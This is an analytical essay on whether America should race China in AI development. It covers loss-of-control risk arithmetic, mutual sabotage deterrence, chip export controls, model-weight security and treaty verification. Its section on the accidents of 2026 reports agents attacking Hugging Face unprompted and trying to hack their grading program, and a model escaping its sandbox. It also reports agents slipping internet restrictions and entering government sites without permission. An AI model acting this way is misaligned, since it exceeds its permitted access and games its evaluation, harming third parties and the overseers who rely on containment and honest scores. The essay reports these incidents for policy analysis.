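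Mateusz considers what would happen if a country raced for a decisive advantage and failed to get one. The result might resemble the Cold War, with both sides better armed, neither able to win, and a risk that a smaller war would spread. America would have taken the risks of the race without gaining the advantage that was meant to justify them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear of such attacks could prevent a race. Schmidt and Wang had both earlier urged America to compete harder, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* they warn that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would usually end in extreme escalation.

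*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that no great power would let a rival gain vastly more powerful AI, because the rival might use it to dominate others or might lose control of it. Each would sabotage any rival project that looked likely to produce such AI, and the threat of sabotage would deter both from trying. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

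*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world might drift into this arrangement, and notes that states have sabotaged dangerous technology before. The Allies attacked Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War, America and Israel used a cyberattack against Iran's, and America tried to sabotage North Korea's. Unlike China today, none of those countries could have answered with a nuclear strike on America at the time. The paper says the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

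Both conditions may become harder to meet. *Against racing to AGI* welcomes the idea because it would slow both countries down, but warns that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible. If AI projects could also withstand cyberattacks, only missiles would still threaten them, and each side would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing.

Rendall and colleagues also cite two critical responses from April 2025. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes the plan would need before it could deter anyone.

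A state would have trouble knowing when to sabotage a rival's AI project, because AI improves in many small steps and nobody has agreed which one would justify sabotage. A nuclear attack, by contrast, is unmistakable. A state that acted too early would be attacking an ordinary commercial laboratory, but if it waited too long, its rival's AI might be able to defend itself. The state would also have to repeat the sabotage, because a company with copies of its models elsewhere can start again once it has replaced its chips.

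If the threat of sabotage did work, neither country could gain a decisive advantage by going faster. It would only make its rival feel it had to act sooner. Protecting a laboratory against Chinese spies would preserve the American lead, but it would also take away Beijing's quieter ways of checking on the laboratory and slowing it down.

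## Weighing a lost lead against a loss of control

The fourth premise of the race argument is that speed prevents more danger than it adds. Going faster lowers the chance that China builds very powerful AI first, but raises the chance that American developers lose control of their own AI. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each chance changes and how bad each outcome would be. Nobody knows these four numbers well, but the comparison shows what a supporter of speed has to believe.

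### The comparison

Suppose going faster cuts the chance of a Chinese win by *f* and raises the chance of a loss of control by *r*. If a Chinese win would do harm *W* and a loss of control would do harm *L*, going faster is worthwhile only if

*f* × *W* > *r* × *L*.

In other words, *W* / *L* has to be larger than *r* / *f*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that faster development cuts the chance of a Chinese win from 15% to 10% and raises the chance of a loss of control from 5% to 8%. Then *f* is 5 percentage points and *r* is 3, so faster development is justified only if a Chinese win is more than 0.6 times as bad as a loss of control.

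This comparison depends only on how much speeding up changes the probability of each outcome. A 40% chance that China wins is not by itself a reason to hurry, because hurrying might barely reduce that chance. The table shows how bad a Chinese win has to be, relative to a loss of control, for speeding up to be justified.

| Fall in the chance of a Chinese win | Loss of control 1 point likelier | 3 points likelier | 6 points likelier |
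|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Where the number is above 1, going faster makes sense only to someone who would rather lose control of AI than see China win. The top row matters because, with drafting, going faster may widen the American lead by only a month or two.

*W* and *L* are also averages. If a loss of control scores 100, Chinese domination might score 80 and a temporary Chinese edge only 10. If one Chinese win in five led to domination and the rest to a temporary edge, the average would be 24, far below the 60 needed in the example. An American can therefore think Chinese domination almost as bad as a loss of control and still reject faster development. But some losses of control would do limited damage. If their average were 30 instead of 100, a Chinese win would be 0.8 times as bad as a loss of control,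 and faster development would be justified.

### If China lost control itself

A Chinese developer that won the race might also lose control of its AI. If the chance of this is 20%, one Chinese win in five would be as bad as an American loss of control, so preventing Chinese wins is worth more. In the example, speeding up is then justified if a Chinese win in which China keeps control is more than 0.5 times as bad as a loss of control, instead of 0.6. If the chance were above 60%, speeding up would be justified even if Chinese domination did no harm. People who think Chinese laboratories are reckless therefore have a better argument for speed than people who only dislike the Chinese government.

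This assumes that American speed doesn't affect Chinese caution. If Chinese developers hurry in response, their chance of losing control might rise from 20% to 30%. Without the sprint, the chance that China wins and then loses control is 20% of 15%, or 3%. With the sprint, it is 30% of 10%, which is also 3%. The sprint then no longer reduces the chance of a Chinese accident, and the threshold goes back to 0.6. If the Chinese risk rose to 40%, the threshold would be 0.67, higher than when the calculation leaves out Chinese accidents.

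### What a Chinese lead could do

*W* should include only the harm that a Chinese lead would add, because much of what Americans fear from the Chinese government could happen even while China was behind.

Repression inside China is the clearest case. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. The police picked out suspects with a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, years before good chatbots existed. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Language models could extend this surveillance to every citizen's messages, but models a year behind America's would be good enough for that.

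More powerful AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, as Soviet troops did during the failed coup of August 1991. A government with reliable machines in those jobs would not have to worry about refusals. China could eventually build such machines even if it trailed the United States. An American lead would therefore help the Chinese people only if Washington used it to stop their government, which would be difficult and dangerous.

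A lead in AI matters more for coercion abroad. China can already restrict trade without AI, as it did with Australian barley and wine in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid. In 2024, American agencies said Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of American power, water and transport companies, which didn't require a lead in AI either. But if only China had a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview was on its release, its threats would be much stronger until its victims caught up.

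Anthropic adds that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. If Beijing set them, other governments might be able to buy surveillance systems more easily and have more trouble objecting to them. A country's influence over these rules and norms depends as much on how widely the world uses its products as on whether it has the best model.

The Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, so AI is not the reason for a possible war there. To invade, China would have to carry a large army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide and keep it supplied. AI could guide drones, track ships and disable Taiwan's communications, and Chinese leaders might come to believe it would let them win quickly. Over the next few years, the number of missiles and landing ships and America's willingness to fight will probably matter more than AI. An American lead in AI could also make war more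 likely if Beijing feared permanent domination, so the harm of such a war is not only a reason to develop AI faster.

### American, Chinese and global standpoints

People who would suffer differently from a Chinese win can reach different answers from the same probabilities. The figures below are invented. They use the example of 15% to 10% and 5% to 8%, with a loss of control scored at 100 for everyone.

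| Standpoint | Harm from a Chinese win | Expected harm that speed prevents |
|---|---|---|
| American official | 80 | 1 |
| Citizen of a distant third country | 30 | −1.5 |
| Chinese official | −20 (a gain) | −4 |

The American official should favour speed and the other two should oppose it. Third countries would disagree among themselves, since a Taiwanese or Japanese citizen might fear a Chinese win more than an American does. People in these countries would suffer from a loss of control as much as Americans, but they have no vote on how fast American laboratories work. Kumari (2026) adds in *AI slow down* that they could lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race.

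By this reasoning, Beijing should welcome a slower America even if it doesn't intend to slow down itself. Yet the Chinese foreign ministry called the September appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering". Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state report that relays interviews from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, helps explain why. It quotes one expert, Ma Jihua, as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The proposals also came with demands for tighter export controls, which would hurt China regardless of the pace of AI development. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's position may change when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

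From a wider human standpoint, everyone counts equally, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. The benefits that a slowdown delays count too. Dario Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. A loss of control that killed everyone would mean more than eight billion, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut that risk by at least about 0.07 percentage points.

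OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, 30 November 2026) distinguishes commercial, national and human perspectives on AI, and says that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the essay concludes that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Anyone who holds that view consistently can't accept a higher risk of losing control in return for a better chance of beating China.

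### The accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei describes how the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it called a real competitive disadvantage. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, the September pause followed several breaches. In one, an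 agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, and users' images leaked. In others, agents got into government websites without permission. In early December, it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended. OpenAI also cancelled a model's release that autumn.

These events show that safety measures were failing at the current pace of development. They don't prove that a slower company would have avoided the failures, because a badly built sandbox can fail however fast the company is moving. But the pauses are fairly strong evidence that pace contributed, since OpenAI would be unlikely to have given up weeks of work if it had thought its precautions were keeping up.

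Speed also leaves less time to learn from each failure. Suppose a company needs four months to find and fix the dangerous flaws in a new model. It can finish that work before the next model if it builds one every six months, but if it builds one every three months, it will start each model before it has understood the flaws in the last.

Much of this haste comes from competition among American companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to dominate the market before selling shares to the public. It compares them to Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

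Boeing's case also shows how accidents cause delays. After two crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the 737 Max for 20 months. Suppose an AI company saves a month each year by skipping precautions, and a serious accident would stop its work for ten months. The company would lose time on average if skipping precautions raised the yearly chance of such an accident by more than ten percentage points. If the government responded to an accident by stopping every American laboratory for ten months, China could catch up.

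Competition also makes the risk harder to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He may be right to keep the methods secret, but outsiders have to judge the fourth premise without most of that evidence.

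### The administration's refusal to slow down

President Trump called demands for guardrails a "SICK conspiracy" that would only benefit China, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*. On 22 September Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create. The administration has accepted some precautions besides its incident channel with China, but it has refused to slow development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, recommended steps similar to the independent evaluators Amodei wanted.

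One defense of this refusal is that a loss of control won't happen. If *r* is zero, any reduction in the chance of a Chinese win is worth having. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Trump dismissed some of the fears in roughly these terms. The incidents at OpenAI count against his view, because they were small losses of control, even though OpenAI eventually stopped them.

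Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China won suggests a different defence, in which *W* is about as large as *L*. That would be enough in the first example, since 5 is more than 3. It wouldn't be enough if speed cut the chance of a Chinese win by two points and raised the chance of a loss of control by three. Bessent would need to show that *f* is larger than *r*, which his remarks about how terrible a Chinese victory would be don't address.

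The most powerful models are currently American. As long as that is true, slowing them down delays the first really dangerous model, whatever China does. Officials could still argue that an American slowdown is useless while China carries on. John Strand, a security expert quoted by TechRadar, doubts that restrictions can work unless the major laboratories and both countries move in the same direction. The officials' argument becomes much stronger once China has caught up.

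The refusal may not last, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Trump could still veto a bill.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of badly behaved agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

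He thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the problems that researchers need to solve. He wrote that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

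His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if they could find ways to check compliance. Leicht points out that the industry would first have to define a slower pace, which could mean limits on capability, compute or the share of resources that goes into new models. If even one major developer refused to join, the risk could remain almost as high as before.

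Amodei still wants America to stay ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were level, both would have every reason to keep pushing the technology forward, and almost nothing would hold them back. On this view, a lead is useful because the leader can use some of it to take more care over safety.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that developers could build it safely. He proposed a law with five parts:

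- Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block dangerous ones.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- Models could not pass certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved too.

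Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next frontier model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller experiments continue. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

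Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when it is ready. Anthropic had also told investors in October about the delay, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. This makes the announcement less impressive, but as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement to investors would have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

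The newsletter writer thezvi makes a more basic objection, that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic concludes it can't build AI safely but doesn't explain why he thinks it can or how he would find out if he was wrong. Amodei also doesn't say whether he would want a pause if China joined it. If he would, his disagreement with people who want a pause is mostly about China. Otherwise, he must be relying on his other two reasons, and competition with China isn't decisive.

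### How long a slowdown would have to last

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, which supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they would gain far too little time. The group's model gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
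|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures assume that companies keep to the waiting periods throughout the coming acceleration. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer one starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous abilities back by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods while they wait, and then use them in the delayed model.

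A waiting period slows AI research by making researchers use older models. In a made-up example, each new model speeds up research by 30%. Researchers who wait 75 days for it lose about 17 days, because they could have done the same work in 58 days with the new model. Over six generations of models, they lose about three and a half months. The total delay grows with each generation and with the amount of help that AI gives, so a waiting period slows recursive self-improvement most when that process is going fastest.

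The larger disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a big difference. Lifland thinks researchers will need many years, even with AI's help, to be highly confident that they know how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead of about seven months is far shorter than that.

Both could be right, because greatly reducing a risk is easier than making it very small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of losing control is 20% and halves with each extra year of research. Two years reduce it to 5%, but getting it below 1% takes five. Suppose also that each extra year raises the chance that China wins by four percentage points, and that a Chinese win is half as bad as a loss of control. Each extra year therefore does as much harm as a two-point rise in the risk of losing control. The first three years are worthwhile because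 they reduce that risk by 10, 5 and 2.5 points, but the fourth is not, because it reduces the risk by only 1.25 points.

If safety research is harder, the risk might fall by only a tenth each year. The first year of delay would then reduce it from 20% to 18%, barely enough to offset the greater chance of a Chinese win, and later years would not be worthwhile. Slow progress on safety can therefore weaken the case for America to slow down alone. It strengthens the case for slowing down together with China, because each year of delay then has a smaller downside. If the risk started at 50%, nine years of delay would be worthwhile, assuming each year still raised the chance of a Chinese win by the same amount.

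But America can't gain nine years on those terms, because once Chinese developers are ahead, further American restraint no longer delays the most dangerous models. How long America can slow down before that happens depends on how much of China's progress comes from drafting behind American developers. If half of it does, then in the catch-up model described earlier, two years at half speed give America one extra year and leave it about a month ahead. If China could manage 80% of the present American pace without help, it would take the lead after about 18 months, and America would have gained only nine months for safety. Amodei's year is therefore possible under favourable assumptions, but his second year is doubtful, and Lifland's many years need China's cooperation.

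Lifland wants America to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under the catch-up model, negotiators would have about eight to ten months before America lost its lead during a pause, because Chinese developers could catch up by learning from existing American models. If the talks failed and Beijing was determined to race, he would have America resume development only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while also trying to slow China down.

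## Export controls, security and agreements as alternatives to speed

America can protect itself against a Chinese lead without developing AI faster. It can keep advanced chips out of China, stop spies from stealing its models, or agree with Beijing that both countries will hold back. The fifth premise of the race argument is that none of these would work as well as speed. That premise is false if any of them, alone or combined, would give about as much protection with less danger.

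The alternatives only have to beat a modest gain from speed. In the catch-up model described earlier, going 25% faster adds 1.4 months to a seven-month lead, and only if China doesn't respond.

### How chip controls work and how they have changed

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The rules also cover most advanced chips made abroad, because the factories use American tools and software.

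BIS classifies chips mainly by their total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, and the main limit is 4,800. In October 2022, BIS restricted only chips that exceeded this limit and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly. BIS restricted those chips a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes the H20 as worse for training models but better for running them, and says it should be banned too.

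The Trump administration has repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. Under the conditions described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers, independent testers in America had to check them, and the government took a 25% tariff. Amodei compared the policy to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, nevertheless pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce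 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200 chips were held in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

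The restriction on rented chips took effect two days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies on that scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously said its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had asked Congress for a law to change this.

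As of the end of 2026, America bans sales of its best chips to China and restricts chip rentals. It permits sales of H200s, but hardly anyone is delivering them.

### How much lead the controls buy

Amodei argued in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got millions of chips too, it could put more talent and money than America into military uses and might take the lead in everything. If it didn't, America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep the chips from China. Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

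He was too confident about smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips were smuggled over several years. At about $20,000 each, the price he gives for DeepSeek's chips, that comes to $13 billion. An even larger leak came through TSMC, which RAND reports made about three million chip dies that Huawei had ordered through another company. Those dies gave China as much computing power as about a million H100s. Chinese companies also stockpiled several years' supply of advanced memory, because news of restrictions planned for December 2024 had leaked in July.

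Epoch's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s by the end of 2025. That passes Amodei's threshold of millions of chips, if older and weaker ones count. China is still competing but has not caught up, partly because dozens of companies share those chips.

RAND expects less from export controls than Amodei does. It thinks they raise China's costs and have slowed China substantially, but can't stop it from training a particular model. China might need 300,000 Huawei 910C chips, more electricity and harder engineering to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s. RAND expected the controls to hurt more as developers needed larger clusters of chips. The delayed models and lower spending plans that followed the November rule are consistent with that, though this evidence covers only a few weeks.

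The catch-up model gives a rough estimate of how much the controls matter. The table uses the earlier estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips about a fifth, along with the earlier estimates of how research speed rises with compute.

| Change | Eventual American lead |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months |
| America develops AI 25% faster | 8.4 months |
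| China loses its rented chips | 7.9 months |
| China loses its rented and smuggled chips | 8.8 months |
| China admits the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 6.0 months |

The last row measures the H200s against China's compute at the end of 2025. China has more compute now, so the H200s would matter somewhat less. About half of each gain would take ten months to appear. The gain from ending smuggling would take longer, because the chips already in China would keep working.

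Cutting off China's access to rented and smuggled chips would add slightly more to America's lead than speeding up American AI development by 25%, and it wouldn't make American labs less careful. Recursive self-improvement doesn't change this comparison much, because the gap depends on the difference between the two countries' speeds, and a lead that compounds does so whether America sped up or China slowed down.

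The controls have drawbacks. The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule to cut Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), though Nvidia said other customers would buy the chips. The larger drawbacks are that China is building its own chip industry and that Beijing has promised unspecified countermeasures.

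### Protecting the models

A country could lose its lead in AI if spies copied its best model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the standard work on preventing this. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. It also defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority.

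RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" advised companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored machines, cut the number of people with access, and pay outsiders to try to steal them. According to the report, no company could yet reach the highest of its five security levels, and doing so would require help from government security agencies.

Chinese intelligence is the attacker that matters here, and companies have been slow to prepare for it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its standard covered criminals and most other groups but excluded state programmes aimed specifically at the company. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic gave the security of its next model's weights as one reason for delaying training in November 2026, which suggests it still wasn't satisfied with its protections.

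One useful defence against theft of a model's weights relies on their size. If the weights take up two terabytes and the company limits outgoing data from the machines that hold them to one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy them. Answers to customers are much smaller, so they can still get through, although a company with many customers would need a higher limit or several separate outbound connections.

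Theft is easy to add to the catch-up model. If spies steal the best model *q* times a year on average, and each theft closes the gap completely, the average gap is

(*a* − *b*) / (*k* + *q*).

With one theft every two years, the American lead averages 4.4 months instead of seven. Going 25% faster raises it to 5.3 months, while preventing the thefts restores it to seven. Even if strict security slowed American research by 10%, the lead would be 6.2 months. Nobody has a reliable public estimate of the theft rate, *q*, and a thief without enough chips would gain less than in this calculation. But if theft is at all likely, speeding up with weak security mostly gives the thief a better model.

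Security also reduces the danger of losing control, because barriers that keep spies from copying a model also make it harder for a model to copy itself. Of the alternatives to speed, security most directly reduces both this danger and the danger of falling behind China.

### What the dialogue with China has produced

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.) The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but described it in almost the same words, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits.

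Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement goes further than a promise Xi and Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the other could check compliance. The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

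The incident channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. That would lower the risk of war by mistake, but it would not limit what either country builds. The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times.

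### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

Some prominent Chinese scientists want a ban on superintelligence as well as dialogue. In October 2025, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed an international appeal to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

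*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to program as well as he could within a year. Liu wrote that if he stopped, other companies would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He sounds like a player in a stag hunt who would hold back if others did. But Liu also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he wanted everyone to have such AI openly and cheaply. Open, cheap access would make a slowdown harder to enforce.

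Chinese officials have been more hostile. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and China's commerce ministry treated the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told the state-run Global Times that the talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. In the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites several experts who thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

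It is fair to call Amodei's plan containment, since he says it depends on keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible". His fear of losing control of AI may still be sincere, but the plan gives Beijing little reason to help. The charge of containment is much weaker against an agreement that limits the United States and China equally.

Xi has complained about unequal access to AI. In July he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned of "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Offering China some of AI's benefits would address that complaint better than only asking it to stop.

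### Plans for an agreement

Lifland wants a deal with China to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project calls the two versions of this deal Plan A and Plan S. Plan B is the fallback if China refuses.

For Plan S, Lifland refers readers to a treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. America and China would lead it, and other countries would join. Its main provisions are these:

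- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of Epoch's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4.
- Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.
- Countries would restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build.

The limit of 16 chips is low because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice.

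The draft goes much further than pacing. It would stop frontier development and roll back what companies may train, forcing them to write off much of their investment. Caps on the compute used for AI research, which Lifland prefers to rules based on a model's abilities, could be set much higher and tightened later. They are also easier to check, because inspectors can count chips, whereas experts still disagree about what a model can do.

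### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Inspectors would start with chip factories. Very few companies make advanced chips or the memory those chips need, so inspectors could compare what the factories shipped with what each country declared. They could then visit data centres, check serial numbers and compare the number of chips with the electricity used.

They would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer keeps a record of the training, and inspectors rerun small parts of it to see whether the results match the snapshots. Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips. If 1% of all the chips have done forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

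Undeclared chips are the harder problem, because sampling can't find them. Huawei fooled TSMC by ordering through another company, and even Epoch's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is very rough. A thousand hidden H100s in an ordinary building that no satellite would pick out could exceed the draft treaty's limit in a month, but the resulting model would be far weaker than today's. With 100,000 hidden chips, a country could get most of the way to Grok 4 in 100 days, but the chips would use about as much electricity as a small city. A very low limit therefore leaves inspectors time to catch a cheat before the violation matters.

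Better methods would use up that margin. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit could match Grok 4 after about four and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is far harder to inspect because it may involve only a few people with laptops.

Each government would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, so Beijing would be very unlikely to accept monitoring software that only Americans had examined. A list of every large data centre would also show an attacker what to target. These are serious obstacles, but engineers from both countries could work on the monitoring before anyone signed a treaty.

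### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can check each other closely. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years. The Soviets were still making a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk and scanned what came out of it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

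The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. The Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

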